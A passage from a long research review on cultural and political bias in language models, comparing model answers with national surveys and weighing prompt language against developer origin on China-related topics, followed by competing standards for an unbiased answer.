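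Another possibility is that models resemble no society at all. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The two most different countries in the data were 0.484 apart, yet most models were further than that from even the closest country. The models answered under 625 scenarios that varied conditions such as economic pressure and social norms, while the people answered the survey without them, so the scenarios may account for part of the gap. Still, the result fits the earlier one on democracy and the economy, because a model that overshoots every Western country is nearer to Finland than to Jordan without necessarily resembling either.

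There is also some evidence against a single default. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Chinese models could lean towards self-expression on the map and still give harmony more weight than American models do.

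The broadest comparison of national opinion comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They put 144 survey questions to eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and asked each model to state what percentage it would give to every option. Their score takes account of the order of the options, which the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores:

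A = average of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile and 0.786 for Egypt. On a four-option question, its answers would be about 0.3 steps away from those of the United States and Chile, and 0.6 steps away from Egypt's. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company, but its answers did not match China's especially well.

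Chile's high score is misleading, because Chilean opinion is close to the average of all 66 countries, and that average matches Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 does. By this stricter comparison, the model matches the United States about as well as the average does. It matches some other developed countries better than the average does, but most countries worse, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

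Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. But Liu and colleagues, who used newer models and the survey's official translations, found that switching to the national language improved the fit in over 82% of 240 combinations of eight models, ten countries and three ways of prompting. For China, GPT-5's score rose from 0.835 in English to 0.860 in Chinese, while for Germany it fell from 0.883 to 0.880.

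Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found almost no benefit from changing the language alone. They put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Translating the questions moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the matching respondents. The task may explain part of the difference, because these models had to pick an answer instead of stating percentages. Asking for percentages may prompt a model to estimate what the public thinks.

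All these comparisons rely on a survey that ended in 2022, and Tao and colleagues used country positions averaged over results from as far back as 2005. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) argues that the survey's seventh wave is still among the most recent and comprehensive sources available. Liu and colleagues add that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave better than the two before it, though they checked only countries that the models already fitted well. Newer data exist for part of the world, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with individual respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24. A few years of social change are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-4o and Jordan, but they could explain smaller gaps.

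### From survey answers to advice

People more often ask a chatbot what to do about their parents or their marriage than ask it to rate its happiness from 1 to 4, and Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict what a model does in such conversations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice directly by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts varied in language and in whether the user named one of ten countries. Two model judges scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study subtracted from the scores a value for each country based on the World Values Survey.

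On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and reversed for Japan, where the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. The study interprets this reversal as a sign that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japanese people.

These numbers are doubtful because of how the study converted the survey answers. Its table puts China at exactly 1.00 on attitudes to authority and Mexico at exactly 5.00, the two ends of the scale. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The conversion probably stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. If so, the survey values and the judges' scores don't measure the same thing. Japan's values for divorce and religion are also exactly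 5.00, so the reversal may come from the conversion.

A separate rating avoids this problem because it doesn't use the survey. One of the judges scored how far the advice promoted personal autonomy, giving 4.64 out of 5 to GPT-5.4, 4.62 to Claude and 4.37 to Gemini. These scores suggest a real lean towards individualism, but the dilemmas may exaggerate it. In several of them, the user has already stated a wish that the family opposes, such as keeping her career, so an assistant that simply sided with the user would also look individualist. The models didn't favour independence in every case, and tended to advise caution when a user wanted to challenge a manager's decision.

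In the same study, advice to users who wrote in English and said they were from India averaged 3.05 for individualism, compared with 4.23 for the American baseline. It is hard to tell whether the models adapted to the user, because the judges were told which country each user came from and may have scored similar advice differently.

Advice about mental health also varies with language. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English. People show a similar difference, so the models may have learned it from them. The comparison doesn't show which advice would help the patient more.

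### Missing knowledge and a tilt in values

A model can misrepresent a society because it has the facts wrong or because its answers favour other values. The exaggerated answer about Russians and sex before marriage is a factual mistake that the survey figures could correct. Durmus and colleagues also give an example of the second problem. One survey question was whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protest or the government should be able to stop them, and 57% of Turkish respondents chose the government. The model predicted this majority view when asked how someone from Turkey would answer. But when asked the question in Turkish, with no request for a Turkish opinion, it chose free speech and defended it as a fundamental right.

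Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's English answers were on average 0.343 away from those of people in the countries tested. Telling it the user's country reduced the distance only to 0.336, while asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. The model therefore had more information about national opinion than its ordinary answers reflected, though some of the remaining distance may come from gaps in that information. Some is also unavoidable, because one answer can't match a divided population. Gemini and Qwen followed the same pattern, but for Claude the two prompts made about the same small difference.

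Knowledge can stay hidden for other reasons. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often contain local knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers until the prompt names the culture, and that naming it also makes the answers more stereotyped. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tests about 80 models in 13 places and traces many of their mistakes in local languages to a weak command of the language. A tester who sees only the wrong answers could mistake this weakness for a lack of cultural knowledge.

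If a model can already predict what most Turks think, teaching it more facts about Turkey would do little to bring its own answers closer to theirs. Developers can instead train it further on a country's survey responses, though this risks making its answers less varied. They first have to decide whether an assistant should match local opinion.

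## Which matters more: the text, the developer or the language of the question

Waight and colleagues trained copies of one model on different text, then gave them the same post-training, and the copies answered differently. Bladon and Bent kept the text the same and compared models before and after post-training, and the answers also changed. Each team held constant what the other varied, so the results don't conflict. Both text and post-training can bias a model, but neither experiment shows how much each contributes to bias in a commercial model that has gone through both.

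The questions also differed. Waight and colleagues asked about real leaders and institutions, which the Chinese government publishes a great deal about. Bladon and Bent asked who was right in invented disputes and left out the most sensitive Chinese subjects. A base model could repeat official phrases about the Communist Party and still favor neither side in an invented dispute over airspace.

Most other studies vary prompt language and model origin, because outsiders can change those, but neither isolates a single cause. Origin covers everything that differs between companies, including how they select pretraining text and how they post-train. Prompt language can affect answers through the pretraining text in that language, the post-training examples in it, or what it suggests about the user. A study that finds language matters more than origin therefore hasn't shown that the text matters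 more than the developer.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The text account mainly concerns the gap between languages in one model, F(Chinese) − F(English). The developer account mainly concerns the change from base model to chat model, which Bladon and Bent report for English prompts. Their data also contain the other comparisons, which favour the text account more than their title suggests. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, all seven would shift the same way only one time in 64. The average shift was small, at 0.32 log-odds, and the Xinhua-style translations may account for some of it.

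Their figures also imply how far post-training moved each model when the prompts were in Chinese:

| Model | Change in English | Change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +3.06 | +1.94 |
| GLM 4 | +1.36 | +0.80 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Llama 3 | about −0.75 | about −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 | about −0.75 | about −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.04 | 0.00 |

In Chinese, Yi moves towards China, unlike in English, and Baichuan becomes the exception. The average move towards the developer's side falls from 1.16 in English to about 0.45 in Chinese. Mistral's unreliable English score explains part of the drop, but Qwen's change also shrinks by a third. The size of the developer's effect therefore depends on the language used to measure it.

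Bladon and Bent also mixed the languages within a prompt. Mistral's score for China was −3.02 when both the story and the question were in English, −0.03 when only the story was in Chinese, and −1.09 when only the question was. They conclude that the story's language accounts for nearly all of the effect, yet changing only the question's language moved the score by almost two points. A short question adds very little Chinese content, so the language itself may serve as a cue.

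The two accounts do conflict over whether post-training creates a preference or strengthens one already learned from the text. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), base models almost never followed misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by the user, but their internal activity already contained a weak trace of the bias. Post-training made this trace three to five times as strong. Something similar could happen with countries, although nobody has shown it. Amplifying the measured score can't explain Qwen's change from −0.15 to +2.91, because amplification doesn't change a score's sign. Amplification could explain the change only if the base model had a pro-China tendency that the multiple-choice test missed.

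The text and the developer are also harder to separate than the two accounts suggest. The same paper notes that Alibaba used earlier post-trained models to filter Qwen 2.5's base training data and write some of it. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship-like behaviour of DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and carries over to models trained on its output. Aleph Alpha suspects something similar happened with Nvidia's model.

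### Sixty issues in two languages

Lim and Röttger (2026) make the most direct comparison of language with a model's origin in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and chose 60 issues, 30 about China from American news, such as the treatment of Uyghurs, and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, such as gun violence. They combined each issue with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts per model. The published statistics fit 12,000 answers per model, so the results apparently rest on one of the three framings.

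GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each answer's stance as only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con or refusal. Gemini scored 0.81 out of 1 against human labels on 500 answers, using a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. It did about equally well in both languages.

To compare two sets of shares, P and Q, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each set lies from the midpoint between them:

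JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)

The square root of this divergence is the distance that Durmus and colleagues used, so both run from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3's answers on the China issues give this example:

| Label | English | Chinese | Midpoint | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 10.9% | 30.2% | 20.55% | 0.034 |
| Mostly pro | 5.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 0.002 |
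| Neutral | 49.4% | 43.4% | 46.4% | 0.001 |
| Mostly con | 23.1% | 11.2% | 17.15% | 0.015 |
| Only con | 11.0% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 0.014 |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.010 |

For "only pro", the contribution is ½[0.109 log₂(0.109/0.2055) + 0.302 log₂(0.302/0.2055)], or ½(−0.100 + 0.168) = 0.034. The six contributions add up to about 0.077. The total for Llama is lower, about 0.02, because its "only pro" share rose less, from 7.0% to 16.7%. The divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction, which the shares show.

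Across all 60 issues, the average divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation. It reverses on the US issues, where divergence averages 0.044 for language and 0.058 for model origin, compared with 0.109 and 0.083 on the China issues. These averages come from per-issue figures, which run somewhat higher than the pooled figures above. Origin clearly outweighed language on six US issues, including American influence in Latin America, and language outweighed origin on two. The other 22 US issues showed no clear difference.

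Two of Lim and Röttger's results contradict their claim that language matters most on China-related sovereignty and human rights. On the treatment of Uyghurs, the divergence was 0.467 between origins and 0.172 between languages. On Tibet, it was 0.414 and 0.167. These two issues account for over a third of the total origin effect on the China issues. Language mattered more on subjects such as China's response to COVID-19 (0.229, against 0.021 for origin) and its push for technological self-reliance (0.211, against 0.010). This pattern fits the legal explanation, because Chinese companies have less freedom over answers about Xinjiang and Tibet than about industrial policy.

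The choice of issues affects the averages too. American reporters write about Chinese spying and fentanyl more than about Chinese railways, so the China list leans towards American grievances. The US list includes China's panda diplomacy, where a favourable answer isn't favourable to the United States. A different 60 issues could easily reverse an overall difference of 0.01. Lim and Röttger treat their findings on origin as descriptive, since they could not separate the effect of origin from that of differences in training data.

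### Why results on Chinese prompts disagree

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five Chinese, five American and one French model on statements about seven topics. They also tested a reversed version of each statement to cancel out any tendency to agree. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards the pro-China end, by 0.84 points on average. Chinese models scored 0.87 points closer to that end than American ones, so origin and language mattered about equally. Switching to Portuguese moved the average by only 0.12 points, so the Mandarin shift is unlikely to be a general effect of leaving English.

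Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar pattern in nine models that describe pictures. They collected 21,708 answers, most of them about politically sensitive images, and used a model to flag those that advanced the Chinese government's account. The flagged share was 16.0% for Chinese prompts and 5.9% for English prompts, and it was higher in Chinese for every model. After adjustment for the model's origin and the task, the odds of a flagged answer were 3.67 times as high with Chinese prompts.

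Yet only five of the seven chat models that Bladon and Bent tested moved towards China when prompted in Chinese (p = 0.45). *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal differences when its prompts about disputes between countries were translated into Russian, French and Chinese with Google Translate.

Bladon and Bent's result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. With seven models, this kind of test can reach significance only if all seven shift in the same direction. Qwen also favoured China so strongly in English that asking in Chinese could do little to push it further. The subject probably matters too, because official Chinese text discusses the Party and Xinjiang at length but contains little that would affect how a model judges an invented border skirmish. This would explain why language effects are clearest in studies of real institutions and policies, but nobody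 has asked the same models both kinds of question.

Researchers also disagree about whether language affects Chinese and American models equally. Guey and colleagues found almost no interaction between a model's origin and language, whereas Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones. The answer can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. In Yang and colleagues' data, Chinese prompts raised the flagged share from 7.1% to 18.7% for Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% for the others. The rise for Chinese models was larger in percentage points (11.6 against 4.8) but smaller in odds (a factor of 3.0 against 4.2).

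A language gap alone can also hide the effect of origin, as it does for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Waight and colleagues' project addresses this in *Cross-Model Audit*, which treats every pairing of model and language as a player in a tournament. Nine models and two languages make 18 players. Model judges pick the more favourable of two answers, and a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from such results, gives each player i a strength sᵢ so that

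P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A player 40 times as strong as its opponent would win 40 of 41 comparisons, or about 98%. Some comparisons are between languages and others are between models, so both effects are measured on the same scale.

The findings are most consistent in showing that a model's origin matters more on sensitive topics. Guey and colleagues found a gap between American and Chinese models of only 0.14 on the dollar's dominance, but 1.18 on Xinjiang and 1.50 on Taiwan. Yang and colleagues found a gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models of 12.5 percentage points on sensitive images and 3.2 on less sensitive ones. Their result is less secure, because they tested only two non-Chinese models and the overall gap shrank by half under another judge.

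Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen picture models. The share of answers that advanced the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Chinese web text probably did not change that much in that time, so Alibaba's choices are a more plausible cause. However, the models also grew, and the newest has a different design.

On general values, by contrast, neither the developer's country nor the language of the question matters much. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two values questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese changed this only slightly. A company can evidently train a model to follow the official line on Taiwan without making its answers about family or fairness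 resemble those of people in China.

### Whether models infer what the user expects

Ozerov, who works at the testing company Vals AI, proposes a third way the language of a question could affect the answer. A model may take English as a sign that the user expects an Anglo-American perspective, and simplified Chinese characters as a sign that they expect a mainland Chinese one. He cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models form internal estimates of a user's traits, such as education, and that altering these estimates changes the answers.

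His tests cover 25 recent models, ten of them Chinese and eleven American. The models answered hundreds of open questions in English, Russian, Spanish, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. An answer counted as pro-China if it endorsed an official position, took the side of government authority, or presented the Chinese government positively by the standards of a Western liberal democrat. Scores ran from −1 to +1. On his chart, which appears to rank the models, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 falls among the Chinese models, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro is below three American ones.

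To test the hypothesis, Ozerov added a system prompt saying that the model was working inside a company, either in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or with no location given. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. This shows that a stated location can change the answers, but not that prompt language works by suggesting a location. A better test would compare the language gap with and without a stated location. Suppose Chinese prompts raise a model's score by 0.4 when they say nothing about the user's location, but by only 0.1 when they state that the user is in Chicago. Inference about the user would then account for most of the gap. If the gap stayed at 0.4, it would have another cause.

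Simplified Chinese characters are standard in mainland China, while traditional ones are used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Answers to questions in simplified characters were slightly but consistently more pro-China, and the difference was much larger in a multiple-choice test. Both the text account and the user hypothesis predict this direction, since the two scripts have different newspapers and readers. If a model drew only on text in the script of the question, the difference in open-ended answers would probably have been larger.

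Some of Ozerov's other results show how much the score depends on the setting. Chinese models typically refused less often and endorsed fewer official positions when he ran them inside Pi or DeepSeek's agent software, which lets a model carry out coding tasks. The training text and post-training were the same, so the software's instructions, or context suggesting that the user was a programmer, must have made the difference. Decision models, which return quick structured choices instead of prose, also gave high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

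Other companies have trained versions of Qwen to remove its pro-China lean. Some of these versions scored lower for that lean, although it still surfaced at times. Further training can reduce the bias whatever its source, so these results don't show where it came from. In routine tasks with no political question, some models used official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. They included OpenAI's newest image model, although OpenAI has no obligation to follow Chinese rules.

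### Experiments that would decide the matter

The first experiment would give the same tests to every saved stage of a fully open model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for social stereotypes, with more than 780 saved versions of open models. In a small Olmo 2 model, the bias developed within the first 7% of base training and changed little afterwards. But *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced another bias, a preference for harmless answer options, mainly to the step of Olmo 3.1's post-training in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The preference jumped at that step, after staying flat while the model learned from sample conversations. It did not appear in a related model whose pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. Biases can therefore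 arise at different stages, so the results for stereotypes can't establish when biases about countries arise.

The test has to work on base models that can't yet answer questions reliably. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences. A version for this subject could compare "Xinjiang's centres provide vocational training" with "Xinjiang's centres hold detainees":

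D = (1/n₁) ln P(sentence 1) − (1/n₂) ln P(sentence 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sentences' lengths in tokens. If the text account is right, the difference in D between Chinese and English should appear early in base training and survive post-training. If post-training creates the bias, the difference should stay near zero until then. A small early difference that later grows several times larger would point to amplification. But Olmo comes from an American institute, so this experiment can't show how Chinese regulation affects a model. Testing that would require a Chinese company to release the saved stages of its own model.

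The second experiment would train matched models with and without the disputed official text, then post-train copies of each in two ways. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) carried out a version of the second step in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained copies of two base models on each model's instruction data, which gave four combinations, and measured 32 errors of judgement that people also make. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. But their base models differed in many ways, and in this experiment they should differ only in the official text.

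Let F₁A be the favourability of a model trained with the official text and given post-training A, F₀A that of the same model without the text, and F₁B and F₀B the scores under post-training B. The average effects of the text (T) and of the post-training (P) are

T = ½[(F₁A − F₀A) + (F₁B − F₀B)]
P = ½[(F₀B − F₀A) + (F₁B − F₁A)]

Suppose the scores are F₀A = 0, F₁A = 0.2, F₀B = 1.0 and F₁B = 2.0. Then T is 0.6 and P is 1.4, so post-training matters more. But the text adds 0.2 under post-training A and 1.0 under B, a difference that neither average shows. Repeating the calculation in Chinese and English, with both real institutions and invented disputes, would show whether the rival studies' results differ because they used different questions.

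Researchers should spread the official text through base training at its usual share, rather than adding it at the end as in Waight and colleagues' experiment. The models trained without it should receive other Chinese writing of the same length on the same subjects. Another pair should differ in how much criticism of the government their training text contains, to measure the effect of censorship. Each combination needs several runs from different random starting points. Yahia and colleagues found that the overall stereotype score varied by 4 percentage points across ten runs of one small model, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.

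Such an experiment is affordable at small scale. Yahia and colleagues used 25 existing models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their training data. A clear effect of official text at that size would show that it matters even when it makes up only a realistic share of the training data. A null result would not rule out an effect in larger models, which memorise more.

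## What an unbiased answer would be

Comparing matched models could show why a chatbot's Chinese and English answers differ, but not which answer is biased. That depends on the reference standard, r. People who complain of bias in language models appeal to at least five standards: the same answer in every language, agreement with local opinion, factual accuracy, equal treatment of opposing sides, and respect for international human rights law. There is a good argument for each, and an answer can satisfy one while violating another.

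### Five standards and their tests

Sameness is the easiest to test. A bilingual user who asks about a government twice shouldn't come away with two different pictures of it, and the language of a question is no evidence of what the government did. For any two languages, the test is

F(q, l₁, s, m) − F(q, l₂, s, m) = 0

give or take the difference that rewording the question would produce. In OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company promises something close to this for ChatGPT. A local version may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". But a model that repeats one government's slogans in every language also passes.

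Supporters of local fit would have a model answer as people in the user's country do, so that an assistant in Jordan doesn't default to values closer to Finland's. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the test as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give it. The test is only as good as the survey behind P_H. Where a critical answer can lead to prison, people may not give it to a pollster.

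Accuracy applies only to questions that evidence can settle, but there it has the strongest claim, because a false answer helps nobody who wants to know what happened. To find a tilt, a tester counts errors by direction:

T = (errors that favour a government − errors that count against it) / number of answers

A model that makes 12 favourable errors and 4 unfavourable ones in 100 answers has an error rate of 16% and a tilt of 0.08. The US Federal Trade Commission appeals to this standard in its proposed policy statement on "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". Calvert (2026) points out in *Chilling Political Dissent* that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical. Counting errors also misses omissions, as when every sentence in an account of a dissident's career is true but the account leaves out the arrest.

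Equal treatment means that a model helps opposing sides equally well. The tester sends two requests, q_A and q_B, that differ only in the side they support, scores the quality of the help, and checks that

F(q_A, l, s, m) − F(q_B, l, s, m) = 0

If an unbiased model is one that helps opposing sides equally well, the tester doesn't have to know which side is right, and users can make up their own minds. But someone still has to choose which sides to compare. A model that helped an epidemiologist and an anti-vaccine campaigner equally well would pass the test, but it could still mislead the public.

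Human rights law is useful as a standard because it isn't based on one country's party politics or one company's preferences. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. According to the Oversight Board, the UN committee that interprets the Covenant considers laws against criticising the government incompatible with it. The Covenant limits what governments may do, but the Board extends its principles to AI companies through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when national law conflicts with them. The test is whether a model refuses requests for peaceful political criticism, and whether it refuses more often when the target is a government that punishes such criticism.

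Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, built a broader test from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights, then translated them into seven more languages with Google Translate. A model judge scored the answers of eleven models from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed the limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A high score can be consistent with human rights law, because rights can conflict, as when a government restricts movement to protect public health. The gap between languages is harder to defend, because the language of a question doesn't change whether a restriction is justified, though machine translation may account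 for some of the gap.

### When one answer has to serve two countries

Suppose 80% of people in country A and 30% in country B approve of some practice, and a model expresses approval with probability p in every language. Its distance from local opinion is |p − 0.8| in A and |p − 0.3| in B. These distances add up to at least 0.5, so the larger one is at least 0.25. The best compromise, p = 0.55, is 0.25 from both countries, while always answering "yes" (p = 1) is 0.2 from A and 0.7 from B.

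Any single answer therefore differs from one of the two countries' answers by at least half the gap between them. Real gaps can be almost as large as the one in this example. Americans and Russians were about 42 points apart on Durmus and colleagues' question about democracy and the economy, so a model that gives everyone the same answer must be at least about 21 points from one of them.

A clearer question can sometimes remove this conflict, but better engineering can't. If the user asks what people in A think, "80% approve" is correct in every language. The conflict also disappears if users say where they live, because the answer can then vary with the setting s and still be the same in every language. It remains when someone asks for advice or a judgement without giving a location. A model could infer the country from the language, but it would then give an exile the majority opinion of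 the country they fled.

### The case for adapting to the user

Researchers who want models to serve people with different values call their programme pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that ordinary post-training fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a "Silicon Valley default". *The Culture Within* (2026) compares answers for five English-speaking countries with those for 70 others, and concludes that models treat Anglophone norms as standard. Users elsewhere have to supply context that Anglophone users can leave out, and a mistake in that context does them more harm.

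Sorensen and colleagues describe several ways for a model to be pluralistic. One is distributional pluralism, the local-fit test, in which the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This suits a simulated opinion poll better than a conversation, because chance would decide which answer each user gets. In country A, about eight users in ten would hear approval and the other two would hear disapproval. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The researchers also ask whose opinions a general product such as ChatGPT should match.

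A model can also match a population's overall opinion while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other supporting a proposal. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50:50 split, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

With steerable pluralism, the model faithfully reflects a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. The user can choose the standard, within limits the developer sets. But *NepPlural* (2026) cites newer work by Sorensen and others that found that training models to follow instructions makes them harder to steer through examples and context in the prompt. Another problem is that a model that adapts too readily tells users what they already believe. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls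 pluralism that merely combines preferences "necessary but incomplete", because a model that defers to each user never shows any of them the disagreement between them.

Overton pluralism comes closest to giving everyone the same answer while still fitting local views. It is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. In the example above, it could give users in both countries the main arguments on each side and add that 80% approve in A and 30% in B. The text could be identical in every language and would include each country's majority view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another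 to merge their answers.

This doesn't help when the model has to make a decision or give a one-word answer. Somebody also still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If agreement alone is enough, a government that controls the press can make a falsehood "reasonable" by persuading enough people of it, so evidence has to take priority over public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance, and suggest that models state how much support each answer has.

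Almost none of this has been tested across countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism country by country. Researchers don't know how well models cover the views people hold in, say, Egypt.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for equal treatment with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics. In one pair, the requests concern Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

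Anthropic used Claude to grade its competitors' models, which invites suspicion, but GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one was helpful and neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked. The test conditions were also unequal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

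OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics with five phrasings each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scores every answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

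The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The total includes answers unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

The main score in Anthropic's test compares two responses, while OpenAI's test judges each response separately. A model that volunteered its own opinions equally strongly to both sides could therefore do well on the first and badly on the second. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) distinguishes neutrality in a single response from neutrality across all of a system's responses, or across all the models in use.

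Neither company gives results in these publications for any language other than English. Anthropic says that its test mainly concerns current US politics and did not assess international contexts. OpenAI began with American English. It reports that the main kinds of bias were consistent across regions in early results, but it publishes no figures. Even if the same five faults occur everywhere, they could be much more common in Chinese than in English.

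Both companies take most of the opposing sides in their tests from American politics, so extending the tests to other countries would require more than translating the questions. For China, a tester would have to decide whether the opposing side is a dissident, a foreign government or a rival current within the Communist Party, and the result would depend on that choice.

### Criticism where the law forbids it

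Suppose a user asks for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, where insulting the monarch is a crime. Sameness requires only that the model treat the request alike in Thai and English, so it could refuse in both. Local opinion is a poor guide because Thais who dislike the monarchy risk prosecution if they say so. Accuracy requires the flyer's claims to be true but doesn't determine whether the model should write it. Equal treatment requires a model that writes a flyer against King Charles III to write this one too, but also allows it to refuse both. Only the human rights standard clearly requires the model to write the flyer.

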